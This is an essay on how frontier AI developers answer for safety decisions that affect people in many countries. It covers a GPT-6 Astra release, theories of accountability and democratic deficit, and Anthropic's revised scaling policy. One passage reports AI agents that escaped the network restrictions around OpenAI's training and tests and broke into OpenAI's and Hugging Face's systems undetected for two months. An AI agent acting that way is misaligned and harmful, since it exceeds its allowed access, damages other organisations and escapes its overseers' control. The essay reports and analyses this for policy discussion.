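# Public accountability and oversight of AI developers whose safety decisions affect people in many countries

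## What accountability means for a safety decision

Accountability is a relationship between someone who holds power and someone with the right to ask how they used it. Ministers are accountable to a parliament, and directors to their shareholders. Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have a less familiar kind of power. They choose how thoroughly to test a model, whether to sell it and which of its abilities to switch off, and people who have never dealt with them bear part of the risk. A safety decision is a developer's choice about training, testing, releasing, restricting, pausing or reporting on a model, when that choice changes the risk to other people. The affected public is everyone whose interests such a decision puts at stake, wherever they live.

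### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026 the American company OpenAI began a phased rollout of its new model, GPT-6 Astra (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). A limited number of organisations got it first. Paying ChatGPT subscribers were to follow within days, as were developers using OpenAI's interface or the cloud services of Microsoft and Amazon. Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rulebook for dangerous abilities. OpenAI therefore set the public version to refuse advanced security work, such as writing code that proves a software flaw can be attacked. It planned to give vetted security specialists fuller access through a programme called Daybreak.

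Readers in Bulgaria could learn all of this from a newspaper report, Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* ("The newest artificial intelligence works wonders. It is on the market from today"). The decision gave Bulgarian firms with a subscription a new tool. A Bulgarian security engineer who wanted the unrestricted functions to test a hospital's software would need a company in California to vet her. If an attacker got past the refusals, the hospital's patients would be exposed even if the hospital had never bought anything from OpenAI, and so would a shopkeeper in Kenya whose payments run on the same vulnerable software. These are risks rather than recorded harms, and the same people might benefit if defenders use Astra to find flaws first, but either way they had to accept the decision.

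OpenAI made the decision to release GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the American government review cited by the company's president was voluntary and did not amount to official clearance, and that Europe had no check before release. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) warns of "authority without consequence" where the company that supplies a model decides and the businesses that use it bear the results. The phrase is a little too strong for this case, since OpenAI would lose customers and face lawsuits if Astra did serious damage, but it does describe how a few people make decisions that expose many others to risk.

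### Kinds of safety decision

A release is the most visible decision a developer makes. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, many of which made it close to inevitable. Decisions differ in whether the developer can reverse them and in who finds out about them, and both differences matter for accountability.

| Decision | Can the developer undo it? | Who learns of it? |
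|---|---|---|
| Training a model | It can stop the run or delete the model, but cannot reverse damage the model does during training | Staff, unless the company announces it |
| Release | It can switch off a model that runs on its own servers; it cannot recall a model that others have downloaded, or harm already done | The public, usually once the decision is final |
| Restriction of some functions | Yes, in either direction and quickly | Users who meet a refusal, and the public if the company explains it |
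| Access for selected users | It can close the account, but not take back what the user has learned or built | Applicants in detail, others in outline |
| Pause, or withholding a finished model | Yes, though nobody gets back the lost time or the forgone benefits | Staff, unless the company announces it or someone leaks it |
| Notice of an incident | No; the company can correct a notice but cannot recover the time it waited | Whoever the company chooses to tell, or whoever the law says it must tell |

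OpenAI provided examples of the last two within a few months. It paused one kind of training for two weeks after a security incident, as Стандарт reported, and at the end of September it pulled GPT-6.1, a planned successor to Astra, amid the worries described in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026). The incident ran from May to July 2026. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, got past the network restrictions around OpenAI's internal training and tests and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. For those two months no outsider could have asked a useful question, and a duty to report known incidents would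 have produced no report, because OpenAI did not know there was an incident. Its decisions about how to train and test were enough to damage another company, even though OpenAI had released nothing.

### Information, debate and consequences

People use "accountability" for almost any virtue in an institution, from openness to good manners. The Dutch scholar of public administration Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), cut the word down to something an observer can check. An actor is accountable to a forum when it must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can put questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a regulator, a parliament, a professional body or a single person such as a minister. The relation has three stages:

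1. Information: the actor tells the forum what it did, and why.
2. Debate: the forum questions the account, including whether it is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate.
3. Consequences: the forum judges, and something may follow for the actor.

Each stage needs an identifiable forum. A developer that publishes a safety report gives information, but it can leave things out, and nobody in particular has a right to question the developer. Bovens therefore treats transparency as only a precondition of accountability. Consultation also falls outside his definition, because it gathers opinions before a decision without requiring anyone to justify the result. Control alone is not accountability either, because a government can order a company to stop without hearing its account.

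Scholars disagree about whether the third stage, consequences, is necessary or whether reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, since otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. He defines consequences broadly, to include fines, a veto, a forced resignation or a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. An audit office usually cannot punish a ministry, but it reports to a parliament that can. An outside evaluator, who tests a developer's models or examines its safety practices but is not employed by it, could work the same way, provided that someone with the power to impose consequences reads the report.

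*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies the three conditions to existing AI oversight. Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of medical devices that use AI as strong, because makers submit evidence before sale, advisory committees debate it, and the agency can recall a product. Frontier developers' voluntary commitments fail all three conditions, because the companies choose what to disclose, answer to no forum and face no body that can penalise them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, falls in between. Rost rates its accountability as adequate because it publishes its findings and answers to Parliament. But it cannot compel a developer to disclose anything or block a release it thinks unsafe, so its own accountability does not make developers accountable. The ratings are one author's, and Rost invites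 others to repeat them, but the finding on voluntary commitments follows almost directly from their being voluntary.

Accountability is also difficult in large organisations because so many people contribute to a decision that a forum cannot tell whom to question. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. The forum can treat the organisation as a single actor, call the person at the top, blame every member, or work out what each individual did. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named owner for every consequential AI decision, with a record of who objected beforehand. This would help a forum find someone to question, but it would also make scapegoating easier. That is presumably why they want any review to judge the quality of the decision and the conditions around it, as well as its outcome.

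Accountability is limited because it works after the fact. It can shape conduct beforehand only because people expect to answer for it later, and that expectation is weak if the harm would be enormous or the company might not survive to pay. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over irreversible decisions has to come before the point of no return. This seems right. A forum that meets only after a dangerous model has spread can help the next developer learn from what happened, but it cannot protect the people already harmed.

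### Answerable to whom?

Bovens's definition does not specify which forum is the right one. In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane address that question for world politics, where no electorate includes everyone affected. They distinguish a delegation model, in which power-holders answer to those who entrusted them with power, from a participation model, in which they answer to those whom their actions affect.

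In a national election, the people who confer power and the people who live under it are nearly the same, but for a frontier developer the two groups differ. Shareholders entrust managers with power over the company, but Grant and Keohane see little reason to expect shareholders to object when a firm gains at the expense of outsiders. Nobody delegated to OpenAI the power to change the risks that hospital patients in Bulgaria face. Accountability based on participation would include those patients, if one accepts that affected people are owed a say, but it provides no obvious procedure for hearing them.

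The delegation model also has two versions, which would lead to different judgments of the same release. If managers are agents, they fail whenever they depart from what their principals want. Trustees have discretion, so they can defend an unpopular decision by showing that it was within their powers and served the purpose of those powers. A developer that says it works for the benefit of humanity is in effect asking to be judged as a trustee, without the delegation that would normally come first.

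Grant and Keohane then list seven mechanisms that already operate across borders. The first four in the table rely mainly on delegation and the other three on some form of participation. The AI examples that use "could" are hypothetical.

| Mechanism | Who holds the actor to account | What the actor stands to lose | An AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors in the same organisation | Career prospects | A chief executive could demote a manager who approved a release against the testers' advice |
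| Supervisory | Another organisation that acts as its principal | Freedom to act, or office | British ministers set up the AI Security Institute and later narrowed its remit, as Rost recounts |
| Fiscal | Funders | Budget | A ministry could hold back a research grant until a developer hands over test results |
| Legal | Courts | Anything from some authority to personal liberty | A court could hear a case against a developer that ignored California's incident-reporting law, SB 53 |
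| Market | Investors and consumers | Capital and sales | Business customers could move to a rival after a breach |
| Peer | Similar organisations | Cooperation | Other developers could stop sharing security warnings with a company that hid an incident |
| Public reputational | Peers and the wider public | Prestige | A researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said the laboratories were "gambling with our lives", as Rosenbacke and colleagues report |

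Grant and Keohane expect market and reputational pressure to be the main constraints on firms at the global level, and to be strongest for companies with well-known consumer brands. OpenAI has such a brand, but a developer that sells its models through other companies' products has less to fear from a boycott. All seven mechanisms also require the person demanding accountability to have some power, whether money, a vote or legal standing (the recognised right to bring a complaint). Poor countries often lack the means to use these mechanisms against a strong actor, and their citizens have even fewer means.

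### Legitimacy, responsibility and liability

Accountability is easy to confuse with three related ideas. One is legitimacy, which concerns whether an actor has the right to decide and whether it can justify its decisions in terms that the people bound by them could accept. Holding an actor to account may strengthen its legitimacy, but cannot make an illegitimate actor legitimate. For example, Rost rates the UK institute as adequate on accountability but strained on legitimacy, partly because a minister created it without legislation.

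Responsibility means having a task or being to blame for how it went. An engineer who ignores a warning is responsible for that even if nobody asks her about it. Legal liability is narrower. It is a duty that a court can enforce under an existing rule, usually to pay compensation or a penalty. A developer may break no law in releasing a model and still have to defend the release before a parliamentary committee. A company can also meet its liability by settling a lawsuit without giving any account of what it did.

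### Across borders

A developer's home state, the country where it is based, can most easily compel it to hand over documents, change a product or stop. OpenAI's home state is the United States. Every other country whose residents bear the consequences of a decision is an affected state. Bulgaria is an affected state in the Astra case, but it has more leverage than most because it belongs to the European Union, where OpenAI wants to sell its products. Kenya has much less leverage. Democracy in the home state does not make up for affected states' weaker leverage. Grant and Keohane point out that the institutions that make a government responsive to its own citizens can work against foreigners, and American voters might reasonably prefer a policy that leaves more of the risk abroad.

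States can also act together through an intergovernmental body, an organisation that they create, give a mandate and hold to account. People most often propose the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material, as a model for AI. The agency's power comes from states by treaty, unlike that of any frontier developer.

The same four questions apply to each of the cases that follow:

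1. Who had the information about the decision, and when did they get it?
2. Who could ask questions that the developer had to answer?
3. Who could impose consequences if the answers were bad?
4. Could people outside the home state do any of these things?

For the Astra release, OpenAI had the test results. American officials could ask questions in a review that the company had joined voluntarily, but the release did not require their formal approval. Customers, including those in Bulgaria, could stop using OpenAI's products. A Bulgarian patient who was not a customer had none of these options and could only read about the release in the newspaper.

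## The democratic deficit argument and its critics

The Bulgarian patient who could only read about GPT-6 Astra in the newspaper may have a complaint even if the model never does her any harm. A company changed the risks she lives with, and she had no part in the decision. Political theorists would call this a democratic deficit, a shortfall between the power that someone exercises over people and those people's ability to authorise, discuss or contest it. They worked the idea out mainly for international organisations. Andrew Moravcsik (2004), in *Is there a ‘Democratic Deficit’ in World Politics?*, could hardly think of a case in which someone had judged such an organisation by democratic standards without seriously criticising it. For frontier developers the argument goes like this:

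1. Some safety decisions expose people in many countries to serious risk.
2. People whom a decision exposes to serious risk have a claim to some say in it.
3. Most of these people, above all those outside the home state, have no say.
4. So the decisions suffer from a democratic deficit.

The conclusion follows from the three premises. OpenAI provided some of the evidence for premise 1 when it rated Astra "Critical" for cyber capability. Premise 3 is roughly true, although customers can leave and the European Union has some power over companies that want to sell there. Premise 2 is harder to defend. If a second bakery opens on a street, the first baker may lose her living, but hardly anyone thinks she should have had a vote on whether it opened.

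Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, gives the usual reason for thinking that people in the patient's position might have a claim to a say. People want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives because without one they are likely to be subject to forces they can barely control. This reason applies to the baker too, so it cannot be enough to establish a claim. One difference is that the baker chose to enter a competitive trade and can change what she sells, while the patient did not choose the software that runs her hospital. Defenders of premise 2 still have to specify which effects give a person a claim.

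### Affected or subjected?

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision significantly affects should have a say in it. Koenig-Archibugi (2016), in *How to diagnose democratic deficits in global politics*, illustrates its appeal with the inhabitants of islands and coasts, whose livelihoods depend on how much the big industrial states emit but who have no formal say over those emissions. Listing everyone a decision affects is difficult, however. Robert Goodin (2007) showed why in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, and Koenig-Archibugi reconstructs his argument.

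Limiting the list to people whom the final decision actually affects is circular, because the decision depends on who takes part. Releasing Astra affects hospital patients, who may face more attacks, while withholding it affects security engineers, who lose a tool. Goodin avoids this circularity by including everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. Whoever sets the agenda could still shut people out by omitting the options that concern them, so he also includes everyone whom any decision arising from any possible agenda might affect. He finds good grounds, at least in principle, for giving "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". He accepts that the effect should be probable and not merely possible, but this limit still leaves an enormous public.

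Since many people would find such votes very impractical, Goodin offers two substitutes. The better one is a limited world government that hears appeals from people affected by states in which they have no vote. The other is a system of international law that obliges states to compensate those people. He designed both for states, but it is easy to imagine equivalents for developers. The Kenyan shopkeeper could ask someone to review a release, or claim for his losses after an attack.

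The all-subjected principle is narrower. Koenig-Archibugi recounts that the philosopher Nancy Fraser prefers it partly because everything affects everyone in some remote way. On her version, people have a claim to a say if they live under the same governance structure and it sets the ground rules for how they deal with one another. The two principles would give different people a claim to a say in the release of Astra.

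| Person | All-affected principle | All-subjected principle |
|---|---|---|
| An American who never uses AI | Included, if attacks on software she depends on are probable | Included in making American law on releases, but not in OpenAI's own decisions |
| A Bulgarian engineer with a subscription | Included | Arguably included in setting OpenAI's terms of use, but not in making American law |
| A Bulgarian hospital patient | Included, if the hospital's software is at risk | Not included |
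| A Kenyan shopkeeper who takes electronic payments | Included on the same condition | Not included |

The engineer's case depends on whether a company can govern people or only sell them things. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that frontier developers do something close to governing, because the guardrails they build into models shape what people around the world can say and obtain. If so, every user is subject to a developer's rules, but the patient still is not, since she follows none of them.

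Koenig-Archibugi also sees problems with the narrower all-subjected principle. If subjection means a legal duty to obey, the principle leaves out people whom a state coerces without expecting them to follow its laws. If it means coercion, the principle leaves out everyone whose life a decision disrupts without coercion. That definition also runs into Goodin's circle, because whether anyone uses coercion depends on who decides. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, suggest treating the all-subjected principle as a subset of the all-affected one, which has to supplement it in any case. The wider principle seems to fit AI risk better, because an attacker who gets past a model's refusals can close a hospital in a country where OpenAI has never given anyone an order.

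### The boundary problem

A people cannot vote on who belongs to it, because someone would first have to decide who may vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem, a name that Andrić (2020), in *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?*, traces to a 1983 article by Frederick Whelan. It gives critics of the deficit argument the powerful objection that if the all-affected principle demands a vote for virtually everyone on virtually everything, every institution fails the test, including elected parliaments such as Bulgaria's. Failing it would then not distinguish OpenAI from any other institution.

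The first of Koenig-Archibugi's two answers is that people can use a demanding ideal to compare institutions even if none meets it. An arrangement that lets affected states question a developer before a release comes closer to the ideal than one in which they read about the release afterwards.

His second answer is that early decisions narrow the choices left for later ones. His example is child labour. An international debate first established a particular view of children's work as a problem, and the International Labour Organization became the main body to deal with it. The organisation then worked with the Indian government and donors to design a project that reached villages in Uttar Pradesh. By then few of the big choices remained, so far fewer people had a claim to a say, and a researcher could identify them. Koenig-Archibugi visited four of the villages and spoke to parents.

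The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose a treaty obliged every developer to keep a model's most dangerous cyber functions from the general public. The worldwide public would have a claim to a say in making the treaty, but OpenAI's later choice of which Bulgarian hospitals could use those functions to test their defences would mainly concern the hospitals, their staff and their patients. This is a good answer to the charge that the principle is useless, but it shifts the difficulty to the making of the rules. No such treaty exists, and for now a developer sets the early limits itself, in its own rulebook. A few people in one company therefore make the decisions in which a worldwide public has the strongest claim to a say.

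*Equity, Social Justice, and the All Affected Principle* (2024) also makes the boundary problem matter less. It treats the principle as a way of working out how far democracy should reach when people depend on one another across borders, not as a plan for organising a state or a replacement for citizenship. Someone could accept that the Kenyan shopkeeper has a claim to be heard about Astra without believing he should have a vote in California.

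### Harm that a home regulator does not count

A national regulator could do its job properly and still make a decision that is bad for the world. In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to release a model that would bring its home state a benefit of 20 and cause expected harm of 100, spread evenly over the world's population. (Expected harm is the size of the damage multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance of damage worth 10,000 is an expected harm of 100.) The home state has 4% of the world's people, roughly the share of the United States.

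| | Home state | Rest of the world | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of population | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| Benefit | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Expected harm | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| Net result | +16 | −96 | −80 |

A regulator that counts only residents sees a net gain of 16 and approves. It would keep approving until the total harm reached 500, because 4% of 500 is 20, which equals the home state's benefit. The worldwide harm would then be 25 times that benefit. A larger population would not necessarily change the decision. India has a little under a fifth of the world's population, and an Indian regulator following the same rule would still approve the original release, though by a small margin.

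The numbers depend on the assumptions that harms and benefits fit on one scale, that the regulator knows them in advance, and that it can block the release. They also depend on foreign governments not retaliating and foreign victims not suing, so that none of the harm abroad affects the home state. The least realistic assumption is that nobody abroad benefits. Bulgarian firms that subscribe to Astra presumably benefit from it, and if the rest of the world gained 90 from the invented release, the total would be +10 and approval would be correct. The same bias can also lead the regulator to block a release that is beneficial overall. If residents stood to gain 3 and lose 4, the regulator would block the release even if people abroad gained 300.

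The example is about counting people's interests, which is different from giving them a say. A conscientious regulator could include foreign harm in its calculations and reject the release, and the Kenyan shopkeeper would be safer without anyone having consulted him. That would satisfy someone who cares only about results, but Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, object to judging AI governance only by its outcomes, because this treats the agenda as already settled and ignores who set it. For instance, the regulator's calculations leave out whether better software is worth a small chance of disaster at all.

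A worldwide vote would not necessarily produce the right decision either. Suppose the home benefit is still 20 but the harm is only 10, of which 9.6 falls abroad. The release now does more good than harm, but 96% of the world loses slightly from it and would reject it if everyone voted for their own interests. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby examine several responses, including weighting each person's vote by how much she has at stake. The home state would then outvote the rest of the world by 19.6 to 9.6, while in the original example it would lose by 16 to 96. Both results are right, but somebody would have to measure the stakes, and the developer knows most about them.

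### Why citizens struggle to discuss these decisions at home

The deficit also exists within the United States. American voters have a government with power over OpenAI, but they have little chance to discuss a release before it happens. One reason is secrecy. Abiri distinguishes the opacity that companies create by withholding information as a trade secret from the opacity of the technology itself, which even experts often cannot explain. He is writing about decisions that AI systems make, but both kinds of opacity also make it harder to judge decisions about those systems. Test results stay inside the company, and some of them probably should, since a full account of how a model breaks into hospital software would help attackers.

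Technical difficulty is a weaker reason to exclude the public from AI safety decisions than it seems. Few citizens could check a cyber evaluation, but given a fair summary, they could discuss how much risk to accept and who should bear it. Abiri similarly argues that a company can publish stable principles and give its reasons in plain language even when nobody can explain each output of an AI system. Erman and Furendal worry that companies gain influence when AI is portrayed as too complex for politicians and politics as too clumsy for AI. They mention that the head of OpenAI testified publicly before a US Senate subcommittee and also met lawmakers in private.

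Speed makes the problem worse, because a legislature could hardly find witnesses, let alone hear them, in the few days between the first two stages of Astra's rollout. A longer interval would help only if there were a forum for the discussion. Makers of medical devices face such a forum before they can sell in the United States, but none was responsible for hearing objections to Astra while the decision could still change. Even excellent reasons published on the day of a release come too late for public deliberation, which has to happen before the decision.

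### Could an international body be democratic?

In *Can international organizations be democratic?*, the American democratic theorist Robert Dahl (1999) gives a reason to hesitate before handing these decisions to an international organisation. He concluded that such an organisation "is not and probably cannot be a democracy". He argued, in a passage Moravcsik quotes, that citizens of democratic countries already find it notoriously difficult to control their own governments' decisions on foreign affairs. People scattered over many countries would probably find it even harder to control a more distant body. Dahl also thought that proper public debate would need an international equivalent of parties and candidates competing for office, and nothing of the kind exists for AI.

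This threatens the deficit argument because it suggests that the obvious remedy would replace one remote decision-maker with another. It also casts doubt on premise 2, since it is odd to say people have a claim to something nobody can give them.

The best reply is that people can have more or less of a say. Koenig-Archibugi deliberately leaves open whether that means a vote, the choice of a representative, a chance to argue, or the power to hold decision-makers to account afterwards. An international body that offered two of these might fall well short of democracy, but it would still give the Bulgarian patient more of a say than she has now. Goodin's appeals and compensation are attempts to find something that institutions could actually provide. Dahl's scepticism does rule out calling an international AI agency democratic merely because governments created it, and a badly designed one could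 be further from voters than the US Congress is.

### Courts and central banks

Moravcsik's objection, almost the opposite of Dahl's, is that critics set the standard too high. No existing democracy lets its citizens decide everything, so he thinks an international institution should be judged by whether it does about as well as the national systems people already accept. Those systems give judges and central bankers a good deal of independence. Moravcsik (2002) had earlier argued that the European Union looks unusually remote from voters because of the jobs it does, such as central banking and constitutional adjudication.

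Moravcsik gives three reasons why democracies delegate decisions to insulated bodies. First, some decisions, such as approving medicines, need expertise, and nobody expects voters to make them. Second, citizens want protection against catastrophic losses of life or liberty, but a current majority cannot bind later ones, so they rely on courts. Third, small, well-organised interests often capture elected politicians, in which case an insulated body may serve the majority better. All three reasons seem to fit AI safety fairly well. A supporter of the companies could go further than Moravcsik, who was not writing about private firms, and argue that the people who understand the models should make release decisions.

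A central bank gets its independence from a legislature, which wrote its mandate and can rewrite it, whereas no legislature gave OpenAI the job of deciding how much cyber risk Bulgarian hospitals should bear. Moravcsik's defence of the European Union also rests on the limits on the EU's power. When he wrote, its budget was capped at about 1.3% of the region's economic output, ordinary directives needed between 70% and 100% of the weighted votes of national ministers, and a directly elected parliament could reject them. AI developers face no comparable limits. His concern about capture by narrow interests also counts against leaving the decision with a company that profits from the release.

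Moravcsik accepts that a system with no meaningful participation at any level is democratically illegitimate. Americans participate indirectly, because they elect a Congress that could regulate OpenAI and may legitimately choose not to, but Kenyans have no such indirect control. His objection still holds only as a warning about remedies. He sees no reason to think that slightly more direct participation always makes decisions easier to justify, and an expert regulator with a public mandate might do better than a referendum on every model.

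### The case against "democratizing AI"

Johannes Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He raises five objections. The demand rests on weak grounds because it does not answer a need for legitimation. It duplicates existing governance. Participation uses up resources, which leads to injustices. The demand is also morally short-sighted, so it creates oversights and problems of its own. Finally, it is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt it.

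One objection is that public consultation takes money and time. If OpenAI had to consult people in a hundred countries before releasing Astra, someone would have to translate the test results, and the participants would have to find time to read them. Retired professionals would manage this more easily than shopkeepers in Nairobi. Panels of randomly selected citizens can reduce the problem by paying people to attend, but they still cost money and reach few of those affected.

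Whether Himmelreich's first objection succeeds depends on what kind of power a developer has. If OpenAI only sells a product, it has to obey the law and satisfy its customers, but it needs no more authorisation than a bakery does. Abiri's history of social media suggests that people do not see it that way. Platforms gave their users far more ways to speak and organise, and the public still wanted to know why a handful of firms should set the rules. This is evidence that people demand legitimation, but it does not prove that they are right to, because Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean what people believe about power, whether or not the belief is correct. Premise 2 has to establish that the demand is justified, and the case for this is stronger for a model that could disable hospitals than for one that writes poems.

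The charge of duplication is strongest inside the developer's home state, where courts, legislatures and agencies exist, and weakest for people elsewhere. Himmelreich would make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic instead of widening participation. That is compatible with the deficit argument, which requires only that affected people have some say, and a good regulator could give them that. But his proposal assumes an administration with authority over the decision, and Kenya's has very little over OpenAI. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) argue that eight common objections to democratising AI seem plausible at first but rest on misconceptions, though they grant that the project may have real drawbacks.

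### Do buyers and investors already do the job?

A believer in markets could reject premise 3, arguing that people do have a say through what they buy and where they invest. A bank that builds its services on Astra will suffer if the model fails, has engineers who can judge it, and can switch to a rival much faster than a parliament can pass a law. Investors watch for lawsuits and scandals. Market pressure also crosses borders without a treaty, since a Bulgarian firm can cancel its subscription as easily as an American one. OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-6.1 amid security worries is at least consistent with concern for its reputation.

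Some of this is true, and for defects that hurt customers it may be the fastest way to discipline developers. It works much less well when the harm falls on someone else. In the invented example, suppose the developer's customers and shareholders get the benefit of 20 and bear 1 of the 100 in harm. They gain 19 overall, so they have good reason to carry on. The patient has no subscription to cancel, and a customer's influence depends on how much she spends, not on how much risk she faces. Customers also cannot punish failures they do not know about, and even OpenAI did not know for two months that its agents had broken out.

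Lawsuits could give investors a financial reason to care about harm to outsiders. If courts made developers pay for harm to third parties in any country, damage to a hospital in Bulgaria would also be a loss for shareholders. But this requires three things that markets cannot supply themselves: a court that accepts foreign claimants, a rule that makes the developer liable, and enough evidence to show that the model caused the damage.

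### What a company can and cannot become

Erman and Furendal, political scientists at Stockholm University, argue that the democratic deficit would remain even if a developer published its test results, invited critics from affected states and changed its plans in response. Their argument rests on a distinction between "democratic agents" and "agents of democracy".

A democratic agent decides on policies and laws on behalf of people who have authorised it to do so. Authorisation can be direct, as when European citizens elect the European Parliament, or indirect, as when elected governments choose the members of the European Commission. An agent of democracy needs no authorisation. It strengthens democratic values such as accountability, transparency, inclusion and deliberation through the way it makes its own decisions. On this view, AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning organisation that scrutinises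 automated decisions, may already be an agent of democracy.

Technology companies are not democratic agents, because nobody has authorised them and they represent only themselves. Erman and Furendal add that a company would not become one by faithfully passing on citizens' concerns, since its authority would still come from the wrong source. A developer could survey a million people and follow their wishes exactly, but it would still have chosen to run the survey and could choose to stop.

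They also doubt that this will change, because of where a company's influence comes from. They distinguish moral authority, which comes from pursuing goals widely regarded as good, from epistemic authority, which comes from being a trusted judge of knowledge, and from market authority, which comes from economic weight. International law has turned some private bodies into democratic agents by giving them a mandate. The Geneva Conventions, for example, give the International Committee of the Red Cross the task of monitoring how states apply humanitarian law. But states usually delegate such tasks to organisations with moral authority, and seldom to companies. Developers have market authority and a good deal of epistemic authority, since their research informs their regulators. That makes them useful witnesses but also raises the danger that they will capture the regulator.

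So companies can at most be agents of democracy, and only if their commitments are more than "ethics washing", a display of good values to win customers' trust. Erman and Furendal consider this role valuable. A developer that discloses its tests and answers questions makes it easier for others to build democratic control later. Their conclusion about companies is partly a prediction, because the definitions would allow a group of elected governments to give a developer a public mandate. But governments seem to have little reason to choose the company whose conduct is in question. It might make more sense to give the mandate to outside evaluators, whose authority is epistemic and who could then examine a model on behalf of people in Bulgaria and Kenya as well as the developer's home state.

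## Decisions companies take alone: Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, looked like a candidate for Erman and Furendal's "agent of democracy" because it had made one of the industry's most specific safety commitments. In 2023 it promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026. Six weeks later it kept its most capable model off the market, although no law required it to. Together, these decisions are a reasonable test of leaving such choices to a developer, because they include both a relaxed commitment and voluntary restraint.

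### The pledge to pause

Anthropic had made the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for catastrophic risks. As Anthropic (2026) explains in the post announcing the rewrite, the policy's commitments were conditional. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, Anthropic had to have certain safeguards in place. For example, a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon needed a package of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), meant to stop customers from misusing the model and criminals from stealing it. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on them.

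In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last edition before the rewrite, Anthropic promised publicly that it would neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If it could not put ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it would use equally strong interim measures, such as blocking some answers. If it had no adequate interim measures, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If a model still in training became as capable as one needing ASL-3 security, Anthropic said, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

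A footnote weakened all of this by allowing Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge how much risk AI posed and press the American government to regulate. Williams and Freund point out that the first edition limited this exception to an "extreme emergency" and that Anthropic broadened it in the second.

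Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. In it, the company now presents most of the stricter safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry and says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

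| Situation | Edition of May 2025 | Edition of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready for a more dangerous model | Pause training or restrict the model until they are | No general duty to pause |
| Anthropic is clearly ahead of every competitor | The same duty | Delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
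| All competitors at the frontier have strong safeguards | The same duty | Delay until its own safeguards match theirs |
| A competitor has weak safeguards | May lower its own requirements, if it acknowledges the risk and lobbies for regulation | May go ahead, but must explain why in a public report |
| Thieves backed by a state might steal the model | Must protect against them once AI can dramatically speed up AI development | Recommends that the industry protect against them |

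Anthropic did not lower any existing protection, and it promised to keep ASL-3 whatever its competitors did. In April it added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit (Anthropic, 2026), as any company is.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with more disclosure. Every three to six months, it now publishes a Risk Report that covers all its public models and any internal models that pose significant extra risk, and gives its reasons for continuing. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals on which it grades itself.

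### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument has some force, but every developer can use it. Suppose five developers each contribute 2 percentage points to a total 10% risk of catastrophe. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would only reduce the risk to 8%, but if they all continue for that reason, it stays at 10%. The new policy does make this reasoning visible. When it plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body described below, must both approve the Risk Report.

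Anthropic had also found its thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a lengthy laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Meanwhile, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. A single company might also be unable to put in place some of the safeguards that the higher levels implied. The research institute RAND had described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

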